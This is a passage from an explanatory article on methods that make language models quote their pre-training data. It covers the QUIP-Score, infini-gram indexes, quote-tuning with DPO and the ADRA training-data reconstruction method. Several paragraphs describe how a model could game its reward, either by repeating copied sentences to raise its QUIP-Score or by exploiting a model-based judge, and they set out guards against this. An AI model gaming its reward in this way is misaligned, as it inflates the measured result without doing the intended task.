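Asking for attributable information gave the best results overall, raising scores by two to four points. Telling the model to avoid Wikipedia had little effect, and the score on ELI5 rose slightly. Naming a different source lowered scores much more on the first two sets. This suggests that ChatGPT responded to the style or subject matter associated with a source's name, and was poor at suppressing Wikipedia's wording when told to.

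Asking for a direct quotation worked less well than asking for attributable information, and it made the answers worse. On Natural Questions, the "direct quote" wording lowered the share of short answers that exactly matched the reference from 32.9 to 27.6 per cent. The request for attributable information raised it from 32.9 to 33.9 per cent.

Weller and colleagues then tried this best instruction on other models and reported relative gains in QUIP-Score of 5 to 105 per cent. FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, gained the most, rising from 14.9 to 30.6 on ELI5. Its relative gain was so large because its starting score was low, and it still finished behind Koala, a smaller model based on Meta's Llama, which rose from 24.1 to 32.6. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 went from 38.7 to 44.4 on Natural Questions. GPT-4, which they tested only on ELI5 because of the cost, went from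 21.0 to 24.7.

The instruction did not help the smallest FLAN-T5 models, and it lowered the scores of small OpenAI models. It roughly doubled the score of one FLAN-T5 model but made almost no difference to a version of T5 of the same size that had not learned to follow instructions. To benefit from the instruction, a model therefore needs both memorised text and the ability to act on the request. ChatGPT also quoted more when the names in the question and the answer often occurred together in the Pile. The instruction strengthened this pattern, as expected if it draws out text the model has memorised.

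The approach also worked with two specialised corpora, the United States tax code and articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. Weller and colleagues built a separate filter for each.

| Question set | Corpus | ChatGPT without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | PubMed | 54.1 | 59.6 |
| MedQA | PubMed | 45.1 | 45.9 |
| MedicationQA | PubMed | 36.7 | 39.6 |
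| SARA (tax cases) | US tax code | 4.4 | 13.3 |

The scores for medicine and tax law aren't comparable, as Weller and colleagues warn, so only the change within each row has a clear meaning. The more runs of text a filter contains, the more often ordinary prose will match one of them, and PubMed holds far more text than the tax code. A score of 13.3 against the tax code could therefore reflect a greater amount of deliberate quotation than a score of 45.9 against PubMed.

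Later results with Llama-2-7B-Chat show that an instruction can achieve little in a small chat model. Zhang and colleagues used the same wording as a baseline for quote-tuning, and it raised the score only from 34.9 to 36.2 on Natural Questions and from 26.8 to 28.0 on ELI5. The answers also became 12 per cent longer on Natural Questions and 26 per cent longer on ELI5, so a reader would have had more unquoted text to check.

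### Searching a full index instead

A Bloom filter doesn't record where a phrase comes from or how often it occurs. Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, can find both. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "won the award" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. A program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, then counts the occurrences from where those two entries sit. With a list of document boundaries, it can also use any entry to retrieve the whole document and details such as its web address.

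The length of a phrase makes almost no difference to how long it takes to count. In the Pile, counting took 13 or 14 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase had two tokens or 1,000. The program doesn't need to chain pieces together, and it can't mistakenly join pieces that were apart in the corpus.

The drawback is that the index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. For the Pile's 380 billion tokens, that is about 2.7 terabytes, a hundred times the size of the spaced Bloom filter. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues needed 10 terabytes of disk space and about two days on a machine with 128 processor cores.

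*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44 per cent of the size of the corpus. It compresses the text, keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and works out the missing entries when a search needs them. This makes searches slower, but the system indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine.

| Method | Size for the Pile | Time | Span it can match | Source document |
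|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter with spaced pieces | 27 GB | About 15 milliseconds for a whole text | 50 characters, longer by chaining | No |
| Infini-gram | About 2.7 TB | 13–14 milliseconds per phrase | Any number of tokens | Yes |
| Infini-gram mini | 588 GB | From under 0.4 seconds for 10 characters to 25 seconds for 1,000 in a larger corpus | Any length | Yes |

The small size in the first row depends on the spacing between stored runs. A filter that stores every run, like the one used for the QUIP-Score, needs up to 1.75 bytes per character of text, compared with about 2 bytes for Infini-gram and less than half a byte for Infini-gram mini. A Bloom filter for the QUIP-Score therefore saves almost no space compared with a full index, and a compressed index would be much smaller.

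Speed is a better reason to use the filter. A 500-character answer has 476 runs, and looking them up one after another at 14 milliseconds each takes nearly seven seconds. Quote-tuning requires scoring 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions, which would take a single machine about seven weeks at that rate. Searching for the longest matches directly, or splitting the work among several machines, would shorten this considerably.

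Infini-gram also searches for whole tokens, while many of the QUIP-Score's runs begin or end in the middle of a word, so it could not reproduce the score exactly. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by indexing the raw text. Xu and colleagues use it to calculate a very similar measure, the share of a text's 50-character runs that occur in a corpus, with a new run starting at each word. They use this measure to find test questions that have leaked into web text, and class a question as "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of its runs match.

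Access to the source is the most useful difference for a reader who wants to check an answer, and OLMoTrace uses infini-gram's index to provide it. But a full index doesn't show which document a model learned a phrase from. If "won the award a record six times" occurs in articles about several different players, the search will return all of those articles.

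## How quote-tuning trains a model to quote more

Quote-tuning needs no human judges, because the QUIP-Score determines which of a model's sampled answers the training favours.

### From 32 answers to one pair

Zhang and colleagues began with 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, all of which came with a Wikipedia paragraph that annotators had marked as the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote 32 answers to each question, or 640,000 in all. For each question, a program then looked for two answers that met these conditions:

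QUIP(y_w) − QUIP(y_l) > 0.1

|len(y_w) − len(y_l)| ÷ min(len(y_w), len(y_l)) < 0.1

Here y_w is the preferred answer in a preference pair and y_l is the dispreferred one. The first condition requires the preferred answer's QUIP-Score, which the formula gives as a fraction between 0 and 1, to be more than 0.1 (ten points) higher. The second requires the answers' lengths in tokens to differ by less than 10 per cent of the shorter answer's length.

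Most questions had at least one such pair, since 32 answers can form 496 different pairs. The first version of the paper reports 19,881 pairs, one per question, so only about 120 questions were dropped. Using every valid pair would have given more training data, but questions with many valid pairs would have carried more weight. Zhang and colleagues leave that option to future work.

They also tested the method on text completion, using Llama-2-7B, the version without chat training. The prompts were the first 32 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages, and the model wrote 128 more tokens each time. All the continuations had the same length, so they always met the length condition, which may be why only about ten prompts failed to produce a pair.

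Small differences in wording can decide which answer is preferred. In the pair about *Jeopardy!* and *Wheel of Fortune*, the preferred answer says that *Jeopardy!* "was created by Merv Griffin", a phrase of 27 characters that probably occurs in Wikipedia. The dispreferred answer says that it "was created in 1964 by Merv Griffin", which contains the same fact but interrupts the phrase with the date.

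### Two versions of the selection rule

When a question has several valid pairs, the paper gives two rules for choosing one, which can select different pairs. The rule in the text selects the pair with the highest average score, so that the dispreferred answer also contains a fair amount of quotation. The printed algorithm instead sorts the answers by score, compares the top answer with each lower one in turn, and stops at the first valid pair. If the top answer has no valid partner, the algorithm repeats the comparison with the next-highest answer.

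Suppose a model has written five answers:

| Answer | QUIP-Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 |
| B | 52 | 104 |
| C | 40 | 112 |
| D | 38 | 80 |
| E | 10 | 97 |

The printed algorithm starts with A. It rejects B because its score is only eight points from A's, and it rejects C and D because their lengths differ too much from A's. E is 50 points lower and only three tokens shorter, so the algorithm pairs A with E and stops. But B and C also form a valid pair, with a gap of 12 points and a length difference of 7.7 per cent. Their average score is 46, compared with 35 for A and E, so the rule in the text would choose B and C.

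The first choice trains the model to prefer a heavily quoted answer to one with almost no quotation, while the second trains it on two answers that both quote a good deal. Zhang and colleagues write that sorting the answers achieves the highest average, but this isn't guaranteed. It works if the top answer has a partner of similar length that scores just over ten points lower, which is probably common among 32 answers. It is unclear from the paper which rule produced the training data, and only the code used for the experiments could resolve this.

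The paper's example pair does not quite meet the conditions either. Its answers are 66 and 60 tokens long, which differ by exactly 10 per cent of the shorter one, but the difference must be less than 10 per cent. The dispreferred answer also scores only 1.99, which is hardly a fair amount of quotation. The pair may be only an illustration, but anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper has to decide how to handle both points.

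Many dispreferred answers may still quote more than the model usually does. On the test questions, the untuned model's answers averaged 34.9 and the best of 32 averaged 50.4, so an answer 11 points below the best would typically still be above the model's average.

### How DPO uses the pairs

The last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023. In the older approach, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn higher predicted rewards. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

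L = −log σ( β × [ log( π_θ(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

In this formula, x is the question, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π_θ(y|x) is the same probability for the model being trained, which starts as a copy of the original. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. The expression in square brackets, called the margin, is how much more the preferred answer has gained than the dispreferred one.

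Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the margin to 10 and β is 0.05, the number inside σ becomes 0.5. The value of σ(0.5) is 0.622, so the loss falls to 0.474.

A margin of 10 means that the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times more probable relative to the dispreferred one. Small changes to each token can produce this margin, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers are 120 tokens long, the margin reaches 10 when each token of the preferred answer becomes about 4 per cent more probable and each token of the dispreferred answer about 4 per cent less probable.

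The setting β determines how far the model has to move from the original to reach a given loss.

| Margin | Loss at β = 0.05 | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.007 |

At 0.05, the model needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, so training pushes it further from its starting point. In both columns, the loss flattens as the margin grows, and training shifts toward pairs the model doesn't yet separate well.

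Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 for Llama-2-7B-Chat after trying different values on a small development set. They used 0.1, the usual default for the chat models, for text completion and for three other chat models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Starling. Because only Llama-2-7B-Chat had a setting chosen for it, its gains are harder to compare with those of the other chat models.

The QUIP-Score determines which answer in a pair is preferred, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers would train the model to quote less. But the score doesn't appear in the loss, so a pair with scores of 60 and 10 has the same loss as one with scores of 52 and 40 if the margins are equal. The loss also covers the whole answer, with no extra weight on the quoted words. In the *Jeopardy!* pair, more than two-thirds of the preferred answer's 25-character runs match nothing in the corpus, yet training favours those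 parts as well. If they contained an error, training on that pair would favour the error too. Over nearly 20,000 pairs, such incidental differences should mostly cancel out, while the preferred answer always quotes more.

A lower loss does not by itself prove that the model quotes more. The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and dispreferred answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the probability of the dispreferred one falls more. Zhang and colleagues also report a "reward accuracy" of 86.3 per cent on held-out question-answering pairs and 84.0 per cent on text completion. This term normally means the share of pairs in which training has favoured the preferred answer more than the dispreferred one. Reward accuracy shows that the model can rank existing answers, but scores of newly generated text are needed to show that it quotes more.

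### Why the preferred answers are the model's own

Zhang and colleagues use the model's own answers as the preferred examples, even though a Wikipedia paragraph would score nearly 100. They cite earlier research which found that preference training works better with text the model itself generates. They also argue that a quotation within a complete answer has to fit the question and the surrounding sentences, which would be harder to achieve with a separate passage.

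A copied paragraph would also differ from a chat answer in tone, structure and how directly it addressed the question. The model could then lower the DPO loss by learning any of these differences. Two answers from the same model to the same question, at nearly the same length, differ much less in these ways, so the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

In the experiments, quote-tuning increased quoting more than ordinary fine-tuning did. In text completion, fine-tuning on the real continuations of the 20,000 Wikipedia passages raised the QUIP-Score from 25.7 to only 29.1, while quote-tuning raised it to 59.2. Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the Wikipedia answers from Natural Questions, but found it ineffective and left it out of their main results. Training on real passages may mainly teach a model those passages, which are of little use on other prompts,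 whereas training on comparisons between its own answers can teach it a habit of quoting that applies more widely.

Quote-tuning gives the model no new passages to memorise, since the untuned model produced every preferred answer within 32 attempts. The method has little direct effect on wording the model almost never produces. A sentence that appears in one answer out of 10,000 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing among 32 answers.

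The effect can still extend beyond the answers sampled for training. On test questions left out of training, the quote-tuned Llama-2 averaged 54.5, more than the best of 32 answers from the untuned model. Training therefore made the model more likely in general to use wording that matches its pre-training data.

Some of this wording may reflect an encyclopaedic style more than recalled sentences. The untuned model wrote that *Grey's Anatomy* airs on "ABC", while the quote-tuned model wrote "American Broadcasting Company (ABC)". The quote-tuned model's answer about basketball also spells out "National Basketball Association (NBA)". That name is 37 characters long and contains 13 complete runs, which almost certainly all occur in Wikipedia. Writing names in full can therefore raise the score without quoting any claims, though two printed examples aren't enough to tell how much of the average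 gain comes from this habit.

### What the length condition does

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, so Zhang and colleagues required the two answers in each pair to have similar lengths. To test this requirement, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat again without it. They trained both versions only on Natural Questions and used ELI5 to test whether the effect carried over to other questions. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. They use it to measure fluency, and lower values are better.

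| Model and test set | QUIP-Score | Length in tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: untuned | 34.9 | 115.9 | 4.96 |
| Natural Questions: quote-tuned | 54.5 | 117.6 | 3.78 |
| Natural Questions: without the length condition | 53.6 | 105.9 | 3.88 |
| ELI5: untuned | 26.8 | 179.8 | 3.93 |
| ELI5: quote-tuned | 41.4 | 179.6 | 3.55 |
| ELI5: without the length condition | 40.5 | 154.3 | 3.84 |

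Without the condition, the answers were 9 per cent shorter than the untuned model's on Natural Questions and 14 per cent shorter on ELI5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in score between answers of different lengths. On Natural Questions, answers of about 100 tokens had the highest average QUIP-Score, so without the condition more of the preferred answers were around that length. The model then learned to write answers of that length as well as to quote.

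The length condition made little difference to quotation, raising the QUIP-Score by 0.9 points on both test sets. Zhang and colleagues report no margin of error, so the true effect could be smaller. Overlap with the reference answers was slightly higher without the condition. The condition's clearest benefit is that it rules out shorter answers as the only reason for the gain in quotation.

Shorter answers may still suit a reader who wants less to check. Multiplying the average length by the average unquoted share gives a rough estimate of the unquoted text per answer. On ELI5, this is about 132 tokens for the untuned model, 105 after quote-tuning, and 92 after quote-tuning without the length condition. Whether the reduction helps depends on what the shorter answers leave out.

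### Rewarding the recovery of a known passage

Quote-tuning rewards a match with any part of Wikipedia. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) instead reward a model for reproducing one particular text, to find out whether that text was in its training data. They expected this training to make a model better at reconstructing documents it had already been trained on than other documents.

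Another method gives the model the beginning of a document, usually about half of it for pre-training data, and has the model write 32 continuations. A program scores each one by its similarity to the real continuation, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then writes new continuations and the cycle repeats, whereas quote-tuning samples and scores its answers once, before training.

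Yin and colleagues define three measures of similarity between a model's text y and the real continuation y*:

- Token overlap: |T(y) ∩ T(y*)| ÷ |T(y*)|, where T is the set of different tokens in a text.
- Common sequence: LCS(y, y*) ÷ |y*|, where LCS is the length of the longest common sequence, as in the Rouge-L score used to test Apertus.
- N-gram coverage: |N(y) ∩ N(y*)| ÷ |N(y*)|, where N is the set of different unbroken runs of tokens, from three tokens up to the length of the common sequence.

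Suppose each word counts as a token, the real continuation is "won the award a record six times", and the model writes "a record six times he won". Five of the seven real words appear in the model's text, so token overlap is 0.71. The longest common sequence is "a record six times", which gives 4/7, or 0.57. The real text has nine runs of three or four words, and the model's text contains three of them, so n-gram coverage is 0.33.

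The reward is either the average of the three measures, here 0.54, or n-gram coverage alone. A model can therefore get some reward for a partial reconstruction. The shared phrase "a record six times" has only 18 characters, which is too short to count as a QUIP-Score match by itself.

### Guards against repetition and padding

A model trained by reinforcement learning may raise its reward without doing what the researchers want, for example by repeating a phrase that matches the pre-training data. Yin and colleagues prevent this by counting each distinct token and n-gram only once, so repeating "a record six times" earns no more n-gram coverage than writing it once.

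A model can raise its QUIP-Score by repeating a copied sentence. An answer with one copied sentence of 100 characters and 100 characters of the model's own words has 176 runs of 25 characters, of which 76 match, so it scores 43. If the model writes the copied sentence three times, 228 of 376 runs match and the score rises to 61, assuming that no runs across the joins match. Quote-tuning is less exposed to this problem because the preferred answers come from the untuned model, which was not trained to repeat itself for a reward. A developer who used the QUIP-Score directly in reinforcement learning would probably need to count each repeated run only once.

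Length also affects the two rewards in opposite ways. The QUIP-Score divides by the length of the model's answer, so leaving out unquoted words can raise it. Yin and colleagues divide by the length of the real continuation, so a short output gains no advantage, but a long one has more chances to include the right words. They therefore reduce the reward if the output is less than two-thirds or more than one and a half times as long, in words, as the real continuation. For a real continuation of 200 words, an output of 400 words would keep half its reward.

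### Drawing out a passage without teaching it

A reward for similarity to a particular text also gives the model information about that text. With enough training, it could learn a passage that it had never seen before. To limit this, Yin and colleagues compare each output with the real continuation, g_0, and seven distractors, g_1 to g_7, which are usually continuations of other documents. The reward is the highest similarity among the eight:

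r = max sim(y, g_j), for j from 0 to 7

A high reward therefore doesn't always mean the model is close to the real continuation. Yin and colleagues expect a model that has seen the document to match the real continuation more often than one that hasn't. They call this version Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA).

A second version, ADRA+, starts with an estimate p, between 0 and 1, of how likely it is that the document was in the training data, based on the probabilities that the original model gives to its tokens. The expected reward is

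r = p × max(sim with all eight texts) + (1 − p) × max(sim with the seven distractors)

The real continuation strongly influences the reward when p is 0.9, but when p is 0.1 the reward depends mostly on the distractors, so training does little to make the model reproduce the real text.

Yin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy the texts directly. Using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, they measured how well each method separated documents that had been in the training data from documents that had not. The separation improved as reinforcement learning continued and got worse with supervised fine-tuning, probably because supervised fine-tuning taught the model both kinds of document. This supports the idea behind quote-tuning that rewarding a model's own text draws out what it has stored better than giving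 it the text to copy.

### How much text the reward recovered

Yin and colleagues measure detection by the percentage chance that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 50. ADRA+ reached 78.4 for books, 60.6 for Wikipedia articles and 92.4 for scientific papers. Sampling continuations without further training gave 73.6, 54.3 and 81.5. Across all their experiments, they report an average improvement of 10.7 per cent over the next-best earlier method.

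For quotation, the amount of real wording the models recovered matters more. The next table shows this as n-gram coverage, in per cent, for documents in the training data. The first three rows cover pre-training data, and the other four cover texts used in later fine-tuning: competition mathematics, user conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat) and multilingual instructions (Aya).

| Text and model | Average before | Best of 32 before | Average after ADRA | Average after ADRA+ |
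|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia, Qwen2-7B | 7.6 | 16.7 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Scientific papers, Olmo3-7B | 2.4 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AIME problems, Tulu2-7B | 5.7 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Olympiad problems, Tulu2-7B | 5.0 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| WildChat, Tulu3-8B | 24.0 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 40.4 |
| Aya, Tulu3-8B | 23.9 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 |

Coverage of the pre-training texts stayed low, even though the models were given a large part of each document and the reward depended on the rest. The average after training exceeded the best of 32 attempts before training only for Aya and, with ADRA+, for WildChat. Yin and colleagues take the larger gains on fine-tuning data as a sign that models memorise this text more strongly because they see it late in training.

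Part of the rise may also come from sampling temperature. Yin and colleagues used a lower temperature after reinforcement learning, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. The samples are also small, with 64 training documents in each run for scientific papers and only 16 for AIME.

On Wikipedia, the most relevant case for quote-tuning, exact overlap fell. The model used more of the right words but fewer of the right word sequences. Yin and colleagues suggest that one part of the combined reward dominated the others. A reward that gives credit for single words may work against exact quotation.

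They also tried replacing the word-matching reward with a language model that judged similarity, or with a comparison of numerical representations of meaning. On AIME, the detection score was 81.3 with word matching, 78.8 with the language model and 76.9 with the comparison of meaning, compared with 74.8 without training. They consider rewards based on another model easier to exploit than word matching. Quote-tuning has a similar advantage to word matching because its program can check a match exactly.

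### Any match or a particular text

Rewarding any match suits open questions because nobody has to decide in advance which passage a good answer should quote. The model can combine phrases from several articles and add its own words between them. But the reward is the same for a phrase from the relevant article, a phrase from an unrelated one, and a common expression that happens to occur in Wikipedia.

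Rewarding a model for quoting a particular text can favour the relevant passage, but someone has to supply that passage for every prompt. Natural Questions already pairs each question used for quote-tuning with a Wikipedia paragraph, so a developer could reward the model for quoting that paragraph, or reward it more for that than for a match elsewhere. Neither paper tests this.

Such a reward would tie the quotation more closely to the question, but it would also penalise a good answer that quoted a different article. If the model had not memorised the chosen paragraph, it could receive little reward at first. Longer training might then teach it the paragraph, but that would add text to the model's memory instead of drawing on what it had memorised in pre-training.

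## How much quoting rises, by task and by model

Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after quote-tuning in six experiments. The QUIP-Score rose in all of them, by 10 to 33.5 points. The model answered questions in five of the experiments and continued passages from Wikipedia in the sixth, which produced by far the largest gain.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Quote Their Pre-Training Data* tested the models tuned on Natural Questions on that dataset's full development set, which was kept separate from the training questions. It also tested one of these models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on ELI5. The continuation test used another 2,000 Wikipedia passages.

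The table gives average QUIP-Scores. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the simple baseline is the according-to instruction. Llama-2-7B isn't trained to follow instructions, so its simple baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the real continuations. Best-of-32 reranking samples 32 answers from the untuned model and keeps the one with the highest score. A dash means the paper gives no result for that baseline.

| Model and task | Untuned | Simple baseline | Best of 32 | Quote-tuned | Gain in points | Relative gain |
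|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 19.6 | 56.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ELI5 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 54.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, Wikipedia continuation | 25.7 | 29.1 | 47.9 | 59.2 | 33.5 | 130.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Natural Questions | 33.0 | – | – | 43.0 | 10.0 | 30.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, Natural Questions | 30.0 | – | – | 44.9 | 14.9 | 49.7% |
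| Starling-7B-beta, Natural Questions | 33.8 | – | – | 44.4 | 10.6 | 31.4% |

The paper's examples make the gains look larger than these averages do. In the six pairs of Natural Questions answers it prints from Llama-2-7B-Chat, scores rise by 33.5 points on average, compared with 19.6 for the whole test set. The answer about *The Hunger Games* is more typical, rising from 38.6 to 57.5. Both versions correctly give 2008 as the year of publication and Suzanne Collins as the author. The tuned version shares more wording with Wikipedia but answers the question no better. It drops the titles of the two sequels and adds that the book later appeared in the United Kingdom and other countries.

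A perfect score is also unrealistic. The Wikipedia paragraphs printed as reference answers for the same six questions average about 89, and the one on the phrase "monkey's uncle" scores only 69.6. Its text has stray spaces inside contractions, which would break matches with the version in the filter.

### Where the figure of 130 per cent comes from

According to the published abstract, quote-tuning increases quotation "by up to 130%", a figure that comes from the continuation task alone. On questions, the relative gain was about 55 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and between 30 and 50 per cent for the three newer models. Zhang and colleagues gave a range of 55 to 130 per cent in the first version of the paper, which had no results for the newer models.

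The continuation task probably suits the method better because the prompt is already a piece of Wikipedia, so the model starts in an encyclopaedic style. The model also has no question to answer, so it can continue with any plausible statement that happens to match. The other five rows are a better guide to how much more a chatbot would quote.

The newer models' smaller gains are harder to explain, because these models started from scores similar to Llama-2-7B-Chat's and had about as much room to improve. One possible reason is the DPO setting β, which Zhang and colleagues adjusted only for Llama-2-7B-Chat, leaving the newer models at the default of 0.1. But the continuation experiment also used 0.1 and produced the largest gain, so the default does not by itself prevent a large increase. The paper does not report a run of Llama-2-7B-Chat at 0.1, which would show how much the setting matters.

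The result on ELI5 is good evidence that the increase in quoting carries over to other questions. The model had trained on short factual queries, while ELI5 questions call for explanations. The gain on ELI5 was about three-quarters as large in points and almost the same in relative terms. Both sets are in English and the program checked both against Wikipedia, so the test doesn't show whether the gain would hold in another language or with another corpus.

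### What reranking achieves without training

Best-of-32 reranking is the most informative baseline, because it shows how much the untuned model could already quote. On Natural Questions it raised the score by 15.5 points, or 79 per cent of the gain from quote-tuning. The share was 74 per cent on ELI5 and 66 per cent on continuation. A developer could therefore get most of the increase without changing the model's weights, by sampling more answers and keeping only the best.

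The disadvantage of reranking is that the model has to write 32 answers for every one that a user sees. Quote-tuning also needs many answers, but only once, to build its training pairs. After 20,000 user questions, reranking would have used as many answers as Zhang and colleagues sampled to build the pairs for Natural Questions. A busy service would pass that point quickly, and the tuned model would then take less compute overall, even counting the training run. Reranking may be the better choice for generating a small collection of documents once.

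The two methods could be combined by sampling several answers from the tuned model and keeping the one that quotes the most, but the paper does not test this. It also gives no reranking results for the three newer models, so it is unclear whether tuning beats reranking for them as it does for Llama-2.

### Three measures of answer quality

A model could raise its QUIP-Score by quoting irrelevant text from Wikipedia. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues used two metrics to measure how closely an answer agrees with a reference answer, and used perplexity to measure fluency.

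In the Apertus tests, Rouge-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to the length of the original. A common alternative also divides by the length of the answer and combines the two results, so that long answers don't gain an advantage. The paper does not specify which version it uses. Either way, a correct paraphrase with different words scores low.

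BARTScore is less dependent on exact wording. It uses BART, a language model trained to reconstruct damaged text, to estimate how probable one text is when the model has the other in front of it. For a text y of m tokens and a source text x, the score is

BARTScore = (1/m) × Σ log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A BARTScore of −3.99 means that the typical probability BART gave a token was e^(−3.99), or about 1.9 per cent.

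Perplexity ignores the reference answer. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token_i | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a language model gives to each token. When perplexity falls from 4.96 to 3.78, that probability rises from about 20 to 26 per cent. Researchers take lower perplexity as a sign of fluency because ungrammatical or disjointed text is hard to predict.

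The next table shows all three measures, and the average length in tokens, before and after quote-tuning.

| Model and task | Rouge-L | BARTScore | Perplexity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Natural Questions | 22.4 → 24.2 | −3.99 → −3.93 | 4.96 → 3.78 | 115.9 → 117.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ELI5 | 18.8 → 18.3 | −4.78 → −4.84 | 3.93 → 3.55 | 179.8 → 179.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, continuation | 21.8 → 23.1 | −4.95 → −5.02 | 9.03 → 5.39 | Fixed at 128 |
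| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Natural Questions | 22.5 → 25.7 | −3.97 → −3.82 | 5.03 → 3.13 | 136.7 → 118.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, Natural Questions | 21.4 → 24.4 | −4.03 → −3.97 | 7.60 → 5.76 | 60.1 → 57.4 |
| Starling-7B-beta, Natural Questions | 22.7 → 23.8 | −3.83 → −3.82 | 2.81 → 2.70 | 156.1 → 150.8 |

On Natural Questions, all four models' answers matched the reference answers more closely after quote-tuning. But those references are Wikipedia paragraphs, so a model that uses more of Wikipedia's wording will tend to match them better whether or not it answers the question better. On ELI5, where the questions and answers come from a Reddit forum, Rouge-L and BARTScore both fell slightly. These results are good evidence that quote-tuning did not ruin the answers, but only weak evidence that it improved them.

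Perplexity fell in every row, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the quality of Wikipedia's prose, since many editors have revised it. If that were the cause, ordinary fine-tuning on real Wikipedia passages should have lowered perplexity too. In their baselines, it instead raised perplexity from 9.03 to 9.58, while picking the most heavily quoted of 32 untuned continuations lowered it to 6.63. A likelier explanation is that heavily quoted text contains more stock phrases, which are easy to predict. Repetition would also lower perplexity, and the paper does not report how often the models repeat themselves.

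The perplexity figures for questions have a further problem. Zhang and colleagues calculated them with Llama-2-7B, from which Meta made Llama-2-7B-Chat, and a model tends to assign lower perplexity to text like its own. To avoid this in the continuation experiment, they used another company's model, Mistral-7B. The relationship between the two Llama models can't explain the whole improvement, since the tuned Gemma's answers also had lower perplexity under Llama-2-7B.

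Length also affects how much unquoted text a reader has to check. On Natural Questions, multiplying average length by unquoted share gives an estimated 75 tokens per answer for Llama-2-7B-Chat before tuning and 54 after. Llama 3.1's QUIP-Score rose by only half as much, but its estimate still falls from 92 to 67 because its answers also became 13 per cent shorter. The untuned Gemma writes the shortest answers and leaves about 42 tokens to check, fewer than either Llama model after tuning. The comparison is approximate because the models may divide text into tokens differently, but it suggests that asking for a brief answer could save a reader as much work as quote-tuning.

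### Matching Wikipedia without continuing the passage

In the continuation experiment, the QUIP-Score more than doubled, but Rouge-L against the real continuation rose only from 21.8 to 23.1. The model therefore quoted Wikipedia much more, but its text was hardly any closer to what came next in the article.

Quote-tuning raised the matching share by 33.5 percentage points, about a third of each continuation, but raised Rouge-L by only 1.3 points. If that third had become the article's actual next words, in order, its overlap with the real text would have gone from around 22 per cent to 100 per cent, and Rouge-L would have risen by roughly 26 points, to 48.

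The average may include a few passages that improved a great deal. If the whole rise came from passages that the tuned model reproduced in full, there would be about 33 of them among the 2,000. For nearly all the others, the added matches must come from elsewhere in Wikipedia.

Many of them are probably phrases that occur in a large number of articles. Thousands of entries on Polish villages, for example, contain the words "is a village in the administrative district of". That 46-character phrase would supply 22 matching runs, regardless of which village the prompt named or which district the model put it in. Zhang and colleagues print no continuations, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain comes from such formulas and how much from distinctive sentences in other articles.

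Reranking quoted less than quote-tuning, but its continuations matched the real passage slightly better. They scored 23.8 on Rouge-L and kept the original BARTScore of −4.95, while quote-tuning lowered BARTScore to −5.02.

The answers to Natural Questions show a similar pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat's QUIP-Score rose by 19.6 points, but its Rouge-L against the reference paragraph rose by 1.8. This is weaker evidence than the continuation result, because a good answer can quote another paragraph of the same article. Still, most of the added matches do not seem to come from the paragraph that annotators chose as the answer.

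### The cost in general ability

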